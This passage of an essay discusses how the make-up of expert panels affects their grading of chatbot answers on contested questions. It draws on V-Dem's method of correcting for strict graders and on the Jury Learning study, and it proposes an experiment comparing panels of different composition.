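Suppose two experts rating a country both perceive a level of 0.7. One gives a 3 to anything above 0.5, and the other gives a 3 only at 0.9 or higher. They report a 3 and a 2, although they agree about the country. A model that accounts for their cut-offs can infer that they agree. It also estimates how large each expert's errors usually are and gives less weight to experts with larger errors.

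The model can estimate the cut-offs only if different experts grade the same cases. Most V-Dem experts know only one country well, so the project asks some to grade a second country over a long period and others to grade several countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also given experts short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes, which anyone can grade. Where few experts overlap, the model can't tell whether a country's low grades come from strict experts or bad government. In one trial, it moved some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale even though their experts had given them perfect scores.

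A panel grading AI answers could get the same benefit by having every member grade a shared set of 20 test answers. In Dragomir and colleagues' study, a shared set would have helped show whether the graders of the Argentine answers were simply stricter. It would also stop an organiser from failing a chatbot by choosing severe graders.

The correction can't determine whose values are right, because it assumes that there is one true scale and that no expert consistently gives better grades to worse cases. Those assumptions are reasonable for political killings, since nobody thinks more killings mean more freedom, but not for neutrality. Graders C and E, in the example near the start, ranked five answers about voter ID in opposite orders. If a panel has three members like C and one like E, the model's estimates of neutrality will follow C's order. The model can't represent E's grades as a coherent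 opposite view, so it will treat them as noise from an unreliable grader and give them little weight. With three members like E and one like C, the estimates would follow E's order instead, so the result depends on which view has more members on the panel.

Whoever writes the test answers has some influence too. V-Dem's staff write each vignette to represent a particular level on the scale and build that judgment into the model. To do the same for voter ID, someone would have to decide in advance which answers are more neutral.

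Experts' ratings seem to need less correction when the experts share a well-established scale. De la Cerda, Leslie and colleagues used vignettes to compare how experts in Europe, Latin America, the United States and elsewhere place parties on the economic left–right scale, and found statistically significant but small differences. Graders have no comparably established scale for how neutral a chatbot's paragraph is.

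### Publishing the grades and letting readers choose

An organiser can also let users choose the make-up of the panel. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on a large set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The model predicts how each of those raters would judge a new comment. A user specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six men and six women, and the system draws 100 juries that match, predicts their votes and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

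Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed the choices of 16 of them. On average, these juries changed about 14 percent of the classifications made by a standard model. Comments whose classification changed tended to be more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed about them 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

An organiser who has real grades from experts doesn't need to predict them. She can publish the votes by camp and discipline, as in this invented example:

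| | Left-leaning members who passed the answer | Right-leaning members who passed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Lawyers | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The headline result is that eight of the 12 members passed the answer. The table shows that all the right-leaning lawyers failed it, so a reader might want to know whether they found a legal error or disliked the conclusion. The reader can also see that replacing just two of the members who passed the answer with people who would fail it would end its majority.

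Disclosure still leaves room for abuse. A developer could advertise the verdict of whichever jury rates its chatbot highest, and a reader could choose a jury of people like himself and learn only that they agree with him. Most readers will probably never change the default jury, so it still matters who sets it. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group from a jury, and they want organisations to publish their juries' composition and let outsiders try alternatives.

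Publishing detailed results can also reveal how individual graders voted. Anyone who can identify the three right-leaning lawyers in the example knows how each voted, which could expose them to the public pressure that anonymous grading is meant to prevent. The organiser could combine small groups, but readers would then lose some of the detail they need.

### A test of how much composition matters

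No one has yet measured how much these designs would help an expert panel that grades AI answers. Researchers could find out by giving the same answers to several panels that are planned to differ only in their members.

Researchers might collect 200 answers to contested questions and remove the chatbots' names. Someone who sits on none of the panels would write the rubric and set the pass mark, and the researchers would publish both before recruiting anyone. If each panel wrote its own rubric, differences between rubrics could look like differences between panels. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) used AI raters to place political actors on scales and found that adding definitions reduced the average disagreement between raters from 2.43 to 2.12 points.

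The researchers would then recruit 24 left-leaning and 24 right-leaning experts by lottery, with the same mix of disciplines in each camp, and assign them at random to six panels of eight:

| Panels | Left-leaning members in each | Right-leaning members in each |
|---|---|---|
| Two mostly left | 6 | 2 |
| Two balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Two mostly right | 2 | 6 |

The researchers would need two panels of each type to measure how much verdicts vary for reasons other than composition, such as individual members' habits. If two panels with the same composition differ on 10 percent of the answers, and the mostly left and mostly right panels differ on 25 percent, composition probably accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points. Every expert would first grade all the answers alone, so the researchers could also combine the 48 sets of grades into thousands of hypothetical panels. The real panels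 would then discuss the answers and grade them again, to test whether discussion makes composition matter more.

Some answers should contain planted factual errors. The researchers could then apply a simple majority, equal weights for each camp, bridging and a correction for strictness to the same grades, and see which rule gives the most stable verdicts while still catching the errors. Stability isn't enough, because a rule that gave every answer a failing grade would be perfectly stable. Some answers should also appear twice, to show how often experts repeat their own grades.

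The work would be expensive but feasible. If each grade took 4.7 minutes, the median for lawyers who scored with rubrics in Yang and colleagues' study, the first round would take each expert about 16 hours. The researchers should report the effect of panel composition separately for facts, uncertainty, opposing arguments and taking sides. If changing the panel hardly affects the grades for facts, organisers could choose fact graders for their knowledge alone and use quotas and lotteries only for the other criteria.
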